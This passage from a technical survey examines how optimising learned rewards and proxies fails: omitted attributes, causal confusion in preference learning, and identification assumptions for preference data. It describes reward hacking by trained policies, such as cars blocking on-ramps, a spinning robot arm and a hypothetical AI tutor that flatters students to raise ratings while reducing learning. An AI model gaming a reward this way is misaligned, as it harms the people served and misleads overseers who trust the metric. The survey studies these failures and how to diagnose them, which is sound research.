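where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Raising K much above log(pn) therefore brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. Their experiments went from 600 comparisons to 300,000, an increase that by this rule justifies adding only about 6.2 to K. The best gain grew roughly as √(log n), as predicted. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and also defined the true reward, so the experiments could not detect a gap between people's judgements and their welfare.

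### Omitted attributes

A proxy without measurement error can still do harm if it is incomplete. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world by a list of attributes. For a recommender system, these might be advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. People want more of each, but resources are limited, and the proxy counts only some of the attributes. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the system could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise one the proxy counts.

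Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss has no limit. For every level of utility u, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a closed and bounded (compact) set. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is infeasible or has utility below u. Some omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push utility below any given level.

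*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) argues that compactness is the wrong condition. Suppose utility is happiness plus beauty, x + y, with x, y ≥ 0 and 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. A system that maximises happiness alone ends near x = 4.25 and y = 0. If the world began at x = y = 3, utility falls from 6 to 4.25, but if it began at x = y = 2, utility rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot distinguish the loss from the gain. It also excludes every utility function that has a worst possible value, although proxies can fail under those too.

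Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that every best feasible state keeps some omitted feature above its minimum, which implies that maximising the proxy does not maximise utility. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current state. It implies that maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. In the example, Actual Balance holds when starting at 3 but fails when starting at 2.

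Actual Balance nearly assumes its conclusion, but it gives designers a practical question to ask about each attribute they have left out. The underlying theorem also assumes that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources, which is often false. For example, a firm that rewards only output has little reason to exhaust its staff if tired people produce less.

The obvious remedy is to add the missing attribute to the proxy. If that isn't possible, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding the attribute constant, or regularly updating the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most relative to the resources it uses. Neth objects that both require knowing the things that were too hard to measure. Stopping the optimization when life seems to be getting worse requires less knowledge, but the harm may appear late or have another cause.

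Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a related conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* by measuring how much information about the true reward a designer must supply. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system that optimises a fixed objective over outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount. In the same setting, random behaviour is safe, and limiting the system's capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes.

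### Whether causal structure is needed

None of these results uses a causal graph, and a designer might ask whether one is needed. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking by correlation alone. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy, which excludes absurd proxies such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Optimizing the proxy then counts as hacking if it yields less true reward than the base policy does.

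In a traffic simulator, a policy trained to maximise average speed made cars block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward, which was based on total commuting time, fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. Adding a training penalty for departures from the base policy's states and actions, which did not require a causal graph, improved the true reward to −1,150.

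Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, show how far correlation can go. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and suppose a new policy raises the proxy by p standard deviations and has a chi-squared divergence of χ² from the base policy. The true reward then rises by at least

rp − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²)

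standard deviations. Take r = 0.8 and p = 1. If χ² = 1, the smallest value possible, the policy simply does more of what already scored well, and the true reward rises by at least 0.8. If χ² = 4, the guarantee is only that it falls by no more than 0.24. For actions that the base policy never takes, the correlation implies nothing.

*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that a proxy should be judged by whether the goal responds when the optimiser changes the proxy, rather than by how well the two correlate. Its example is the Watt governor, which adjusts an engine's steam supply to match demand. Optimising a proxy likewise relies on feedback to make improvements in the proxy match improvements in the goal, and it stops being useful when they no longer match.

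The tutoring example supports this view, because the same correlation and tails are compatible with both a gain and a loss in learning. Every variable in the logs could be normally distributed, in which case the tail results would predict no harm from selection. Choosing lessons rated 1.06 above average would find lessons with about 0.85 more learning. But training the tutor until ratings rose by the same 1.06 reduced learning by 0.25.

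Heavy-tailed errors in a proxy can be a symptom of a causal mistake. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose test score underestimated how strongly past recommendations shape a user's tastes. This underestimate gave the score heavy-tailed errors. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the score had a correlation of 0.8 with user satisfaction, but the algorithm with the best score achieved a satisfaction of only 986, when 56,539 was possible.

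A correlation between the proxy and the goal is enough for a designer who only wants more of the base policy's better behaviour. A penalty for departing from the base policy can also prevent harm without a causal graph, but it discourages beneficial new behaviour as well as harmful. A designer who wants the system to do something new has to know which changes advance the goal.

### A diagnostic comparison

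To tell which failure has occurred, a designer needs to measure the goal reliably on a small sample, for example with expert grades or a delayed test.

1. Select existing items by their proxy score, first mildly (the best of 4, say) and then strongly (the best of 1,000), and measure the goal each time.
2. Change items, by editing them or by training the policy, until the average proxy score has risen by the same amounts. Measure the goal again.
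3. Have fresh raters score the selected and the changed items.

The table gives the pattern to expect when only one fault is present.

| Fault | Selecting more strongly | Changing items instead | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed noise | Goal keeps rising, but by less than the proxy | Goal rises about as much as the proxy | Selected items score lower with fresh raters |
| Heavy-tailed independent error | Goal rises, then returns towards its average | Goal rises about as much as the proxy | Fresh raters do not confirm a few enormous scores |
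| Proxy unreliable at extremes | Goal rises, then falls, perhaps below its start | Much the same curve | The fall begins outside the range of the training data |
| Omitted attribute | Goal may rise, then falls as the attribute declines | Same pattern, often stronger | The harm disappears when the attribute is held fixed |
| Causal misspecification | Goal keeps rising | Goal stays level or falls from the first small change | Fresh raters confirm the high scores |

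The entries for noise and independent error assume that the changes do not affect the error. A lever can also do harm through an omitted attribute, as happened with nail size in the Soviet factories. In that case the last two rows describe the same fault, but holding the attribute fixed still shows which path to block.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection should be compared at equal proxy scores rather than at equal KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement, but that the relation between proxy score and gold score was similar for both methods. This similarity suggests that the proxy is unreliable at extremes, which is also the paper's main explanation. A hidden common cause was unlikely because the gold model's only inputs were the prompt and the answer. A factor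 outside those inputs, such as a student's motivation, could not have affected the gold score.

According to the paper, a causal failure should look like noise in such curves, because a useless feature like extra length absorbs effort without lowering quality. This holds only for features that have no effect on the goal. Flattery lowers learning, which is the goal, as soon as the tutor begins to use it. Testing one feature at a time, with small changes, separates the useless features from the harmful ones.

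## What more data can and cannot correct

A proxy can fail because of three different errors, and more data does not help equally with all of them. Sampling error comes from having too few examples, and it shrinks as the designer collects more of the same kind. Missing coverage means the data lack some of the situations in which the system will use the proxy, so only examples from those situations can help. Adding more records of the same kind does not reduce confounding by an unrecorded common cause.

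### A million logged lessons

The company with the AI tutor could run into all three. Its old tutor never flattered anyone, and only the students' motivation linked their learning to their ratings. Suppose the company tests what students learned in n of the old tutor's lessons and fits a line that predicts learning from the rating. The slope is the covariance of learning and rating divided by the variance of the rating, 1/1.25 = 0.8, and its standard error is 0.6/√n. The estimate is 0.8 ± 0.06 with a hundred lessons and 0.8 ± 0.0006 with a million.

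One unit of flattery raises the rating by 1 and lowers learning by 0.5. An analyst who treats the slope of learning on rating as a causal effect will predict that flattery raises learning by 0.8. The million lessons remove nearly all the sampling error, but the prediction is still off by 1.3.

An experiment can estimate the effect of flattery much more accurately than the logs, with far fewer lessons. Before each of 500 lessons, the company tosses a coin to decide whether the tutor flatters the student (f = 1) or not (f = 0). Learning has a variance of 1.25 within each group of about 250, so the difference between the group averages has a standard error of √(1.25/250 + 1.25/250) = 0.1. The coin does not depend on motivation, so the two groups are alike on average, and the company can expect a result of about −0.5 ± 0.1. Even an experiment with four lessons would have a standard error of 1.12,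 which is less than the error in the prediction from a million logs, though still too large to show whether flattery helps or harms.

The old logs contain no flattery and also omit motivation. To see the effect of confounding alone, suppose we instead have logs from a rival's tutor that flatters 75% of the students with above-average motivation and 25% of the others. Flattery occurs at every level of motivation, so coverage is complete. But the flattered students are more motivated by 0.80 on average, so they learn 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 more than the rest. A million of these lessons would give an estimated effect of +0.30 ± 0.002, which has the wrong sign.

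The rival can correct this error by recording whether each student's motivation was above average, but not by adding more students. Within each of the two motivation groups, comparing flattered with unflattered students gives −0.5. This correction needs no experiment, but it works only because the rival knows what its tutor was responding to.

### The robot experiments

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of such errors in learned rewards. The study used three simulated tasks, in which a robot arm reaches for a target, feeds a patient with a spoon, or scratches a patient's itch. Because each task has a known true reward, the researchers could compute preference labels without human annotators and measure exactly how good the final policy was.

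They took a policy trained on the true reward and varied how often it acted at random, from never to always, to produce recordings of good, mediocre and terrible behaviour. Comparing every pair of recordings gives 780 preferences from 40 recordings and 52,326 from 324. They fitted a small neural network to these preferences with the Bradley-Terry model, then trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps. Test accuracy in the table is the share of unseen pairs that the learned reward ranked correctly.

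| Task | Preferences | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 780 | 93.9% | 4.0% | 82.7% |
| Reaching | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 5.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor policy training could not explain these results. With the larger dataset, the failed reaching policy scored 45.0 under the learned reward and the successful one scored 3.4, so reinforcement learning had found a policy with a high learned reward. That policy made the arm fold up and spin. In the training data, faster joint movement went with slightly higher reward, and the learned reward also rose slightly with speed. The spinning arm moved far faster than anything in that data.

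The feeding robot failed for a different reason. Nearly all the recordings showed the spoon approaching from in front of the patient, where the signed distance between spoon and mouth predicts the reward as well as the absolute distance does. The learned reward used the signed distance, so it kept rising as the spoon went past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

Both failures occurred mainly because the training comparisons left out relevant behavior, although Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion. The labels depended only on quantities that the reward model could observe, so there was no hidden common cause. Comparisons that included spinning arms or spoons behind heads would have exposed the mistakes. More data of the same kind helped the feeding robot considerably but did little for the other two. The reaching arm's average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7, even though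 its success rate rose slightly.

More data did correct the learned reward in HalfCheetah, a simulated runner whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. Under the reward learned from 780 preferences, a poor policy scored higher than a good one. With 7,140 preferences the two scored about equally, and with 52,326 the good policy scored clearly higher. The policy trained on that last reward still performed poorly, which the paper attributes to reinforcement learning rather than to the reward.

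Distractor features also made the reaching arm's errors worse. Its reward model received joint angles and speeds, which have no effect on the true reward. Removing these features greatly improved the policy, and performance got worse almost in proportion to the number left in. Removing distractors did not help the feeding robot, because the variable that misled its reward model was a cause of the true reward.

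Mislabelling fewer than 3% of pairs also made the policies much worse, although test accuracy stayed high. The mistakes came from a simulated annotator that chose between recordings with Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always picking the better one. With these labels, a larger dataset appeared to lower performance further, even though the share of mistakes was about the same.

Hidden causes had an even larger effect. When the feeding robot's reward model could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded only 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% in the matching run with all the causes visible. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food. The robot could therefore observe enough to feed the patient, and the failure came from a reward model that could not observe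 enough to learn what feeding consisted of.

More data, a larger network, accurate labels and the removal of distractors all failed to help on the scratching task. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers gave the reward model a variable for whether the robot had just scratched the itch. The network could in principle have computed this from the positions and forces it already received.

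### Why high accuracy is not enough

Test accuracy is an average over the data, whereas optimisation finds the single behaviour with the highest score. When a policy is trained on the wrong reward, its regret is the true reward lost by following it instead of the best policy.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learned reward is correct except for one behaviour, which makes up a thousandth of the data and has a true reward of 0 but a learned reward of 1. The average error is 0.001. This behaviour appears in about 0.2% of random pairs, so the reward model can rank 99.8% of pairs correctly. But a policy that maximises the learned reward will choose the worthless behaviour every time, so if the best behaviour is worth 0.9, the regret is 0.9.

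A short calculation shows what would rule this out. Let r be the true reward and r̂ the learned one, a* the best behaviour and â the behaviour with the highest learned reward. Because r̂(â) is at least r̂(a*), the regret r(a*) − r(â) cannot exceed the sum of the errors on these two behaviours. If every behaviour makes up at least a share p of the data, and the average error is ε, then p times that sum is at most ε. Hence

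regret ≤ ε/p.

With p = 0.001, an average error of 0.001 guarantees only that regret is at most 1, which is always true. To guarantee regret below 0.05, the average error must be below 0.00005.

More data from the same source lowers ε but leaves p unchanged. For a language model, p is practically zero. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ answers of 20 tokens, and no dataset contains more than a tiny fraction of them. The quality of the optimised answers therefore depends on how the reward model generalises beyond its training data, and its accuracy on answers like those it was trained on does not measure this.

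Tien and colleagues measured this gap with the EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions over a chosen set of situations and ignores differences that would not change the best policy. In the feeding task, a reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the training data than one learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the situations that arose when they trained policies (0.164 against 0.130). The same was true of a reward learned with a larger network compared with a smaller one. Choosing the reward that best fit the training data would have meant choosing the worse one both times.

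### Changing what the data contain

Later experiments have mostly changed the kind of data instead of the amount. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, built simulated tasks in which a robot has to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task, so a reward model could fit every label in a task using either colour or size. At test time, the researchers swapped the colours.

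For a standard reward model trained on both tasks together, going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task raised accuracy on the colour-swapped picking task from 57% to 69%, where guessing would give 50%. When each label came with a stated reason ("the cube is larger") and the training method used it, the same increase in data raised accuracy from 73% to 91%. With reasons for only a quarter of 1,000 comparisons, accuracy was 78%. A stated reason directly identifies the feature that mattered, which no number of choices alone could do while size and colour always went together.

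Varied data also helped. In a version where the reward models worked from camera images, models trained on one task each ranked only about 32% of colour-swapped pairs correctly, averaged over four tasks, evidently because they had learned colour. One model trained on all four tasks got about 70% right. The larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two, so only a rule based on size could stay the same across all four. Adding reasons brought the figure above 98%, but the labels and reasons came from a simulator, and real annotators may give vaguer or less honest reasons.

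Choosing comparisons carefully may also help. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces several grid-world tasks, including one in which an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In the recordings the agent usually stops at the goal, so still water predicts success, although the agent could produce it by stopping anywhere. The paper's method picks the recordings whose ranking would most reduce uncertainty about the reward. With the same number of comparisons, it earned the highest average return in five of six tasks, though Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. The method also chooses only among existing recordings, so it cannot supply situations that nobody recorded.

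### Whether success requires causal knowledge

Two theorems suggest that no amount of data can replace causal knowledge. The first, by Miller and colleagues, shows that designing good incentives is at least as hard as finding the causal graph. Their proof uses a procedure that, for any goal, either finds a scoring rule that makes people improve or reports that none exists. Take two variables joined by an arrow of unknown direction, and suppose the second is the goal and people can change only the first, which they can do freely. The arrow must run from the first variable to the second if the procedure finds a scoring rule that works, and the other way if it doesn't. Running the procedure once per arrow therefore gives the direction of every arrow in the graph.

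The proof assumes that wherever there is an arrow, some change to the cause raises the average of the effect. This can fail: if Y equals X multiplied by an independent random number with mean zero, X affects how widely Y varies but not its average. The procedure must also work for every pair of variables and for artificial costs. A designer who has found one good proxy, perhaps by luck, has learned something about only one part of the graph. Miller and colleagues say that these are not hardness results, because causal inference is often feasible.

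*Strategic Classification* also sorts observed features into causal and non-causal ones. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) objects that this distinction can be meaningless, because people often change an observed feature by acting on something unobserved. Exam scores, for example, do not show who studied and who copied. Even a correct graph of the recorded variables may therefore not show whether a rise in one of them reflects real improvement.

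The second theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), concerns what an agent must have learned if it makes good decisions after many different changes to its environment. Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all decision tasks of a certain kind, anyone who knew the agent's best decision under every such change could reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities for all the variables that affect the agent's utility. If the decisions are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and for small regret its error grows in proportion to the regret.

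Decisions can reveal causes. For example, a forecaster bets on rain or no rain, and rain normally has a probability of 0.2. Someone announces that they will force it to rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. The forecaster should switch to betting on rain when q + 0.2(1 − q) exceeds 0.5, which happens at q = 0.375. An observer who sees the switch at 0.375 can calculate that the normal probability is 0.2. If someone also announces that they have moved the barometer's needle, the switching point stays the same, so the observer can infer that the needle does not affect rain. The switching point does change if they announce that they have lowered the air pressure instead, which shows that air pressure affects rain.

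The theorem covers only agents that cope with changes to every relevant variable, and Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have learned less. It also covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect its environment. This excludes most reinforcement learning tasks, including the tutor's, because its flattery changes how much students learn. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such tasks, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper that, according to its title, extends it "even under mediation".

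Neither theorem shows that a designer must draw a graph or use special causal methods. An ordinary neural network might acquire the necessary causal knowledge during training, provided its data identify the causal model. Richens and Everitt note that if the data do not identify the model, the agent cannot learn it and so cannot adapt.

An agent's causal knowledge also does not protect against a bad reward. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with a causal model can find the best policy for any utility function defined on the model's variables, including mistaken ones. A tutor with an accurate causal model of its students could work out how much flattery raises their ratings, and training on those ratings would reward it for flattering them. The designer therefore needs causal knowledge when choosing the reward, even if the agent already has it.

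### The case for scale

The opposing view is that larger models and larger, more varied datasets will remove causal mistakes without any special effort. The best evidence for this view comes from imitation learning, in which a policy copies recorded human actions, although causal mistakes are a well-known problem in that field. For example, a policy that learns to drive from recordings may learn to brake when the brake light is on, because the two occur together in the recordings. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) found that giving such a policy more information can make it worse. They proposed finding the correct causal model through targeted interventions, either by running the policy or by asking an expert.

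Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters on more than 8,300 hours of people playing video games. Models trained this way often repeat the previous action instead of responding to the screen. This problem was pronounced with little data, but with more data and deeper networks the policies relied more on the true causes of the players' actions. They conclude that scaling up the model and the size and diversity of the data is one practical solution, though only for some types of causal reasoning. The players were also presumably responding mostly to things on the screen, which the model could see too.

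An essay on the Alignment Forum, *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, considers what happens when a model cannot observe the cause. Suppose people in shorts buy ice cream on 90% of sunny days and 25% of other days, and the model's data records clothes and purchases but not the weather. In a place where 80% of the days on which people wear shorts are sunny, people in shorts buy ice cream 77% of the time. In a place where only 20% of those days are sunny, they buy it 38% of the time. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both places will predict 57.5%, which is wrong in both. Adding more places changes the average but does not make it right everywhere. Labelling each record with its place would help, because the model could then learn a separate figure for each one.

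One reader of the essay pointed out that language models are trained on a lot of text about causes, including scientific papers, and that most people also learn science from books instead of their own experiments. Another argued that a neural network can infer a hidden variable such as sunshine from its traces, such as sunscreen purchases. A third suggested that the true causal structure compresses the data best, so larger models should eventually learn it. The reply to these objections was that a model can guess at hidden variables but cannot confirm the guess without labels or interventions.

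Both sides are right, but about different kinds of data. More data can reveal the hidden cause if the records contain traces of it, or if other people have already run the experiment and published the results. The tutoring logs contain neither. No published study will report how this tutor's flattery affects these students, though a model trained on text about praise in classrooms might reasonably predict a risk of harm.

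In *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026), language models answered causal questions more accurately when trained on more questions about interventions and about what would have happened if something had been different. The extra data thus contained the kind of information that ordinary logs lack.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) tested imitation in simulated mazes where hidden forces such as wind disturbed movement. When the distribution of these forces changed, every method that ignored the causal structure fell to nearly 0% success. Methods that adjusted for the causal structure kept much more of their performance, but one of them also failed completely in the hardest mazes.

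General ability has not solved the problem either. In *CausalGame* (2026), frontier language models played survival games with hidden confounders and biased samples. All of them stayed well below the best achievable survival rate of about 82%. More computation for reasoning did not consistently help, although better software for running the models as agents raised survival by an average of 6.9%. The models could act and observe the results, so the information was available, but they often failed to use it.

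### Feedback on the policy's own behaviour

The most natural remedy for missing coverage is to collect new judgements on what the trained policy does, retrain the reward model, and repeat. If an arm starts to spin, annotators can mark the spinning as bad. In the video-game project, people similarly took over when the policy got stuck, and their corrections made up less than 1% of the annotated data.

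Tien and colleagues tried repeated feedback in a preliminary experiment. In each of 50 rounds, they took 10 recordings of the latest policy, compared them with one another and with earlier recordings, and trained the reward and the policy further. Test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly. This is evidence against assuming that repeated feedback will work, though a single set-up cannot show that every version would fail.

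Even a loop that works perfectly can correct the reward only towards the judgements it collects. Suppose the tutoring company asks for ratings in its 500 randomised lessons. Coverage is complete because half the lessons include flattery, and assigning it by coin flip has removed the confounding. Ratings have the same variance as learning, so the company will correctly find that flattery raises ratings by about 1 ± 0.1. Further rounds of ratings will make this estimate more precise, but to discover that flattery reduces learning by 0.5, the company has to test the students in those same lessons.

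## What preference data must satisfy to reveal a reward

At best, preference labels reveal which answers people would choose, which may not be the answers that benefit them. Even inferring these choices requires assumptions about how designers collect the labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state these assumptions by analogy with a medical trial, where the treatment is a prompt x with two answers, y and y′. The label L is 1 if the person chooses y and 0 if they choose y′.

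Each person has a potential label L(x; y, y′) for every comparison they could have seen, but the data contain labels only for the comparisons they were actually shown. A reward model has to predict the rest, including labels for answers that will not exist until the trained policy writes them.

### Three assumptions and a proof

Consistency means that the recorded label is the person's potential label for the recorded comparison, L = L(X; Y, Y′). It fails if, say, a display error cuts off an answer, so the person judges something other than the recorded text. Unconfoundedness means that the comparison a person receives is independent of their potential labels. Assigning comparisons at random ensures this. Positivity means that every combination of a prompt and two answers has some chance of appearing in the data.

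The quantity to identify is E[L(x; y, y′)], the share of the whole population that would choose y if everyone saw this comparison. By unconfoundedness, the people who did see it are no different on average from everyone else, and by positivity there are such people, so

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L(x; y, y′) | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′].

By consistency, the potential label on the right is the recorded one, so the right-hand side equals

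E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′].

This is the observed share p of people who chose y. Under the Bradley-Terry model, p depends only on the difference between the two rewards, and solving for that difference gives

R(x, y) − R(x, y′) = log(p / (1 − p)).

The rewards themselves remain unidentified. Nobody compares answers to different prompts, so each prompt's rewards can include their own unknown constant. This matters little when a policy only has to choose among answers to the same prompt. But a designer has to include "no answer" as an option to learn whether an answer is better than none.

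The scale of the rewards is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the reward difference by a number β, which is larger for people who choose more reliably. A difference of 1 with β = 2 produces the same choices as a difference of 2 with β = 1.

### From exact texts to features

No dataset can satisfy positivity for whole texts, because there are too many possible answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace the texts with latent features, properties that nobody has to label directly. Some describe the prompt, such as its topic, and others describe the answer given the prompt, such as its correctness or length.

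Latent sufficiency requires the latent features of the texts to capture everything about the texts that affects the reward. Latent positivity requires every combination of these features to have some chance of appearing. The proof still holds when these two assumptions replace positivity for texts. A reward model can then predict the label for a new pair of answers from old pairs with the same features.

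Prompt features matter even though both answers share them. The best length for a summary is shorter than the best length for a story, so a model that ignored the type of task would get one of them wrong. A prompt feature has no effect on the comparison only if it adds the same amount to the reward of every answer.

Latent positivity fails when two features always vary together. Suppose the reward is az₁ + bz₂, where z₁ is truthfulness and z₂ is confident tone, and z₁ = z₂ in every answer in the data. The difference in reward between two answers is then (a + b) times the difference in either feature, so the data determine a + b but not a or b separately. If a + b = 1, a reward based only on truthfulness and a reward based only on confident tone could fit every label equally well. If a policy then wrote a confident falsehood, the two rewards would score it differently.

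Features that are strongly but imperfectly correlated can be separated in principle, but only with a lot of data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored from 0 to 5 on several qualities. They defined the true reward as a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and used it to label pairs of answers. They built four training sets of 15,000 pairs, which differed in how strongly the difference in truthfulness within a pair correlated with the difference in instruction-following. They trained the reward model on the texts and labels, without the scores.

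Each model was tested on new pairs like those in its training set, and on pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Only these conflicting pairs show how much each quality counts. If the differences between answers in truthfulness and instruction-following are normally distributed with correlation ρ, conflicting pairs make up a share ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π of the data. The second column of the table lists this share.

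| Correlation in training | Expected share of conflicting pairs | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell by 6.7 points on conflicting pairs but only 1.7 on similar ones, so an ordinary test would have missed most of the drop. Across UltraFeedback, the two scores have a correlation of 0.63, close to the value in the third row.

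### People who grade their own prompts

Companies often collect preferences from users who type a question, see two answers and pick one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that this can violate unconfoundedness. For example, medical experts are more likely than other people to ask about niche topics, whose answers are full of jargon, and to prefer such answers. Expertise is then a confounder, because it affects both which answers users see and which one they pick.

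Suppose, for example, that half the labellers are experts, who prefer the technical answer to any question 80% of the time, while the other labellers prefer it 20% of the time. If experts write 90% of the niche questions and 10% of the everyday ones, the technical answer wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of comparisons on niche questions and 26% on everyday ones. The reward model will learn to score technical answers higher on niche questions. But the type of question has no effect on either group's preferences, and if questions were randomly assigned to labellers, the technical answer would win 50% of the time on both types.

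The 74% prediction holds as long as experts keep writing 90% of the niche questions. It fails when patients start asking about rare diseases, because they will receive technical answers that only 20% of them want.

Recording who is an expert solves the problem if both experts and non-experts have labelled both types of question, because the designer can then estimate preferences separately for each group. The requirement that each group label each kind of comparison is called overlap. If only experts have asked about rare diseases, the data cannot show what other people would want to read about them.

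The second experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied the overlap. It used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Some labellers judged pairs of answers for helpfulness and others judged different pairs for harmlessness, and the two groups saw different sorts of prompts. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell had added synthetic labels in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), so that every pair had a label for both objectives. With these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, with 50% to 100% of prompts matching the labeller's objective. At 50%, prompts are effectively random with respect to the objective.

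All three reward models received the labeller's objective as an input. The simplest treated it as one more feature. A two-headed model learned a single representation of the text and scored it separately for each objective. An adversarial model was also trained to remove information about the objective from that representation. The table shows accuracy on mismatched comparisons, such as a helpfulness judgement on a prompt written to provoke harmful behaviour.

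| Matching prompts in training | Simple model | Two-headed model | Adversarial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

With no overlap, all three models did little better than guessing on mismatched comparisons, and the more elaborate models had no advantage. On matched comparisons, the adversarial model was most accurate (68.4%) when 90% or 100% of the training comparisons were matched, where the confounding was worst. Replacing a tenth of the training data with mismatched comparisons raised the model's accuracy on mismatched comparisons by more than five points. Real users seldom state their objective, so a company would usually have less information than these models had.

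The confounder can also be an annotator's temporary state. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that paid annotators' working conditions may change their preferences, and that a reward model would learn the change. The paper presents this as plausible and testable rather than established. For example, if annotators reach the hardest prompts at the end of a shift, fatigue could look like an effect of difficulty. Shuffling the tasks would prevent this, but would not help if everyone was tired all day.

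### Labellers who want different things

Random assignment makes the average label trustworthy, but an average may not serve people well when they disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity, mood or instructions. They prove that when there is hidden context, a standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating another answer from the pool.

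The proof takes a few lines. Let p(a, b) be the share of labels that prefer a to b, and let û be the learned reward. When every pair is equally likely to appear, the best fit to the data satisfies, for each answer a,

Σ p(a, b) = Σ σ(û(a) − û(b)),

where both sums run over all the other answers b, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) is the Bradley-Terry probability for a reward difference of d. The left side is the Borda count apart from a constant factor. The right side is larger for answers with a higher û, so both rank the answers in the same order. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces this equation back to the mathematician Zermelo, who assumed that a single Bradley-Terry model had produced all the choices.

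Borda counts don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income American students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it then raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But 80% of labels favor leaving it out, so the learned reward is 1.39 lower for mentioning the grant than for leaving it out.

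The learned ranking can also go against the majority. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B and C 60% of the time each, so its Borda count is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its count is 0.7. The reward model therefore scores B above A and predicts that only 42% of people prefer A to B, when 60% do. If the designers had left C out of the comparisons, the model would have ranked A first, so the reward depends on which other answers the designers include.

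Labellers can exploit this rule. If the 60% pretend to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 0.4 and A comes first.

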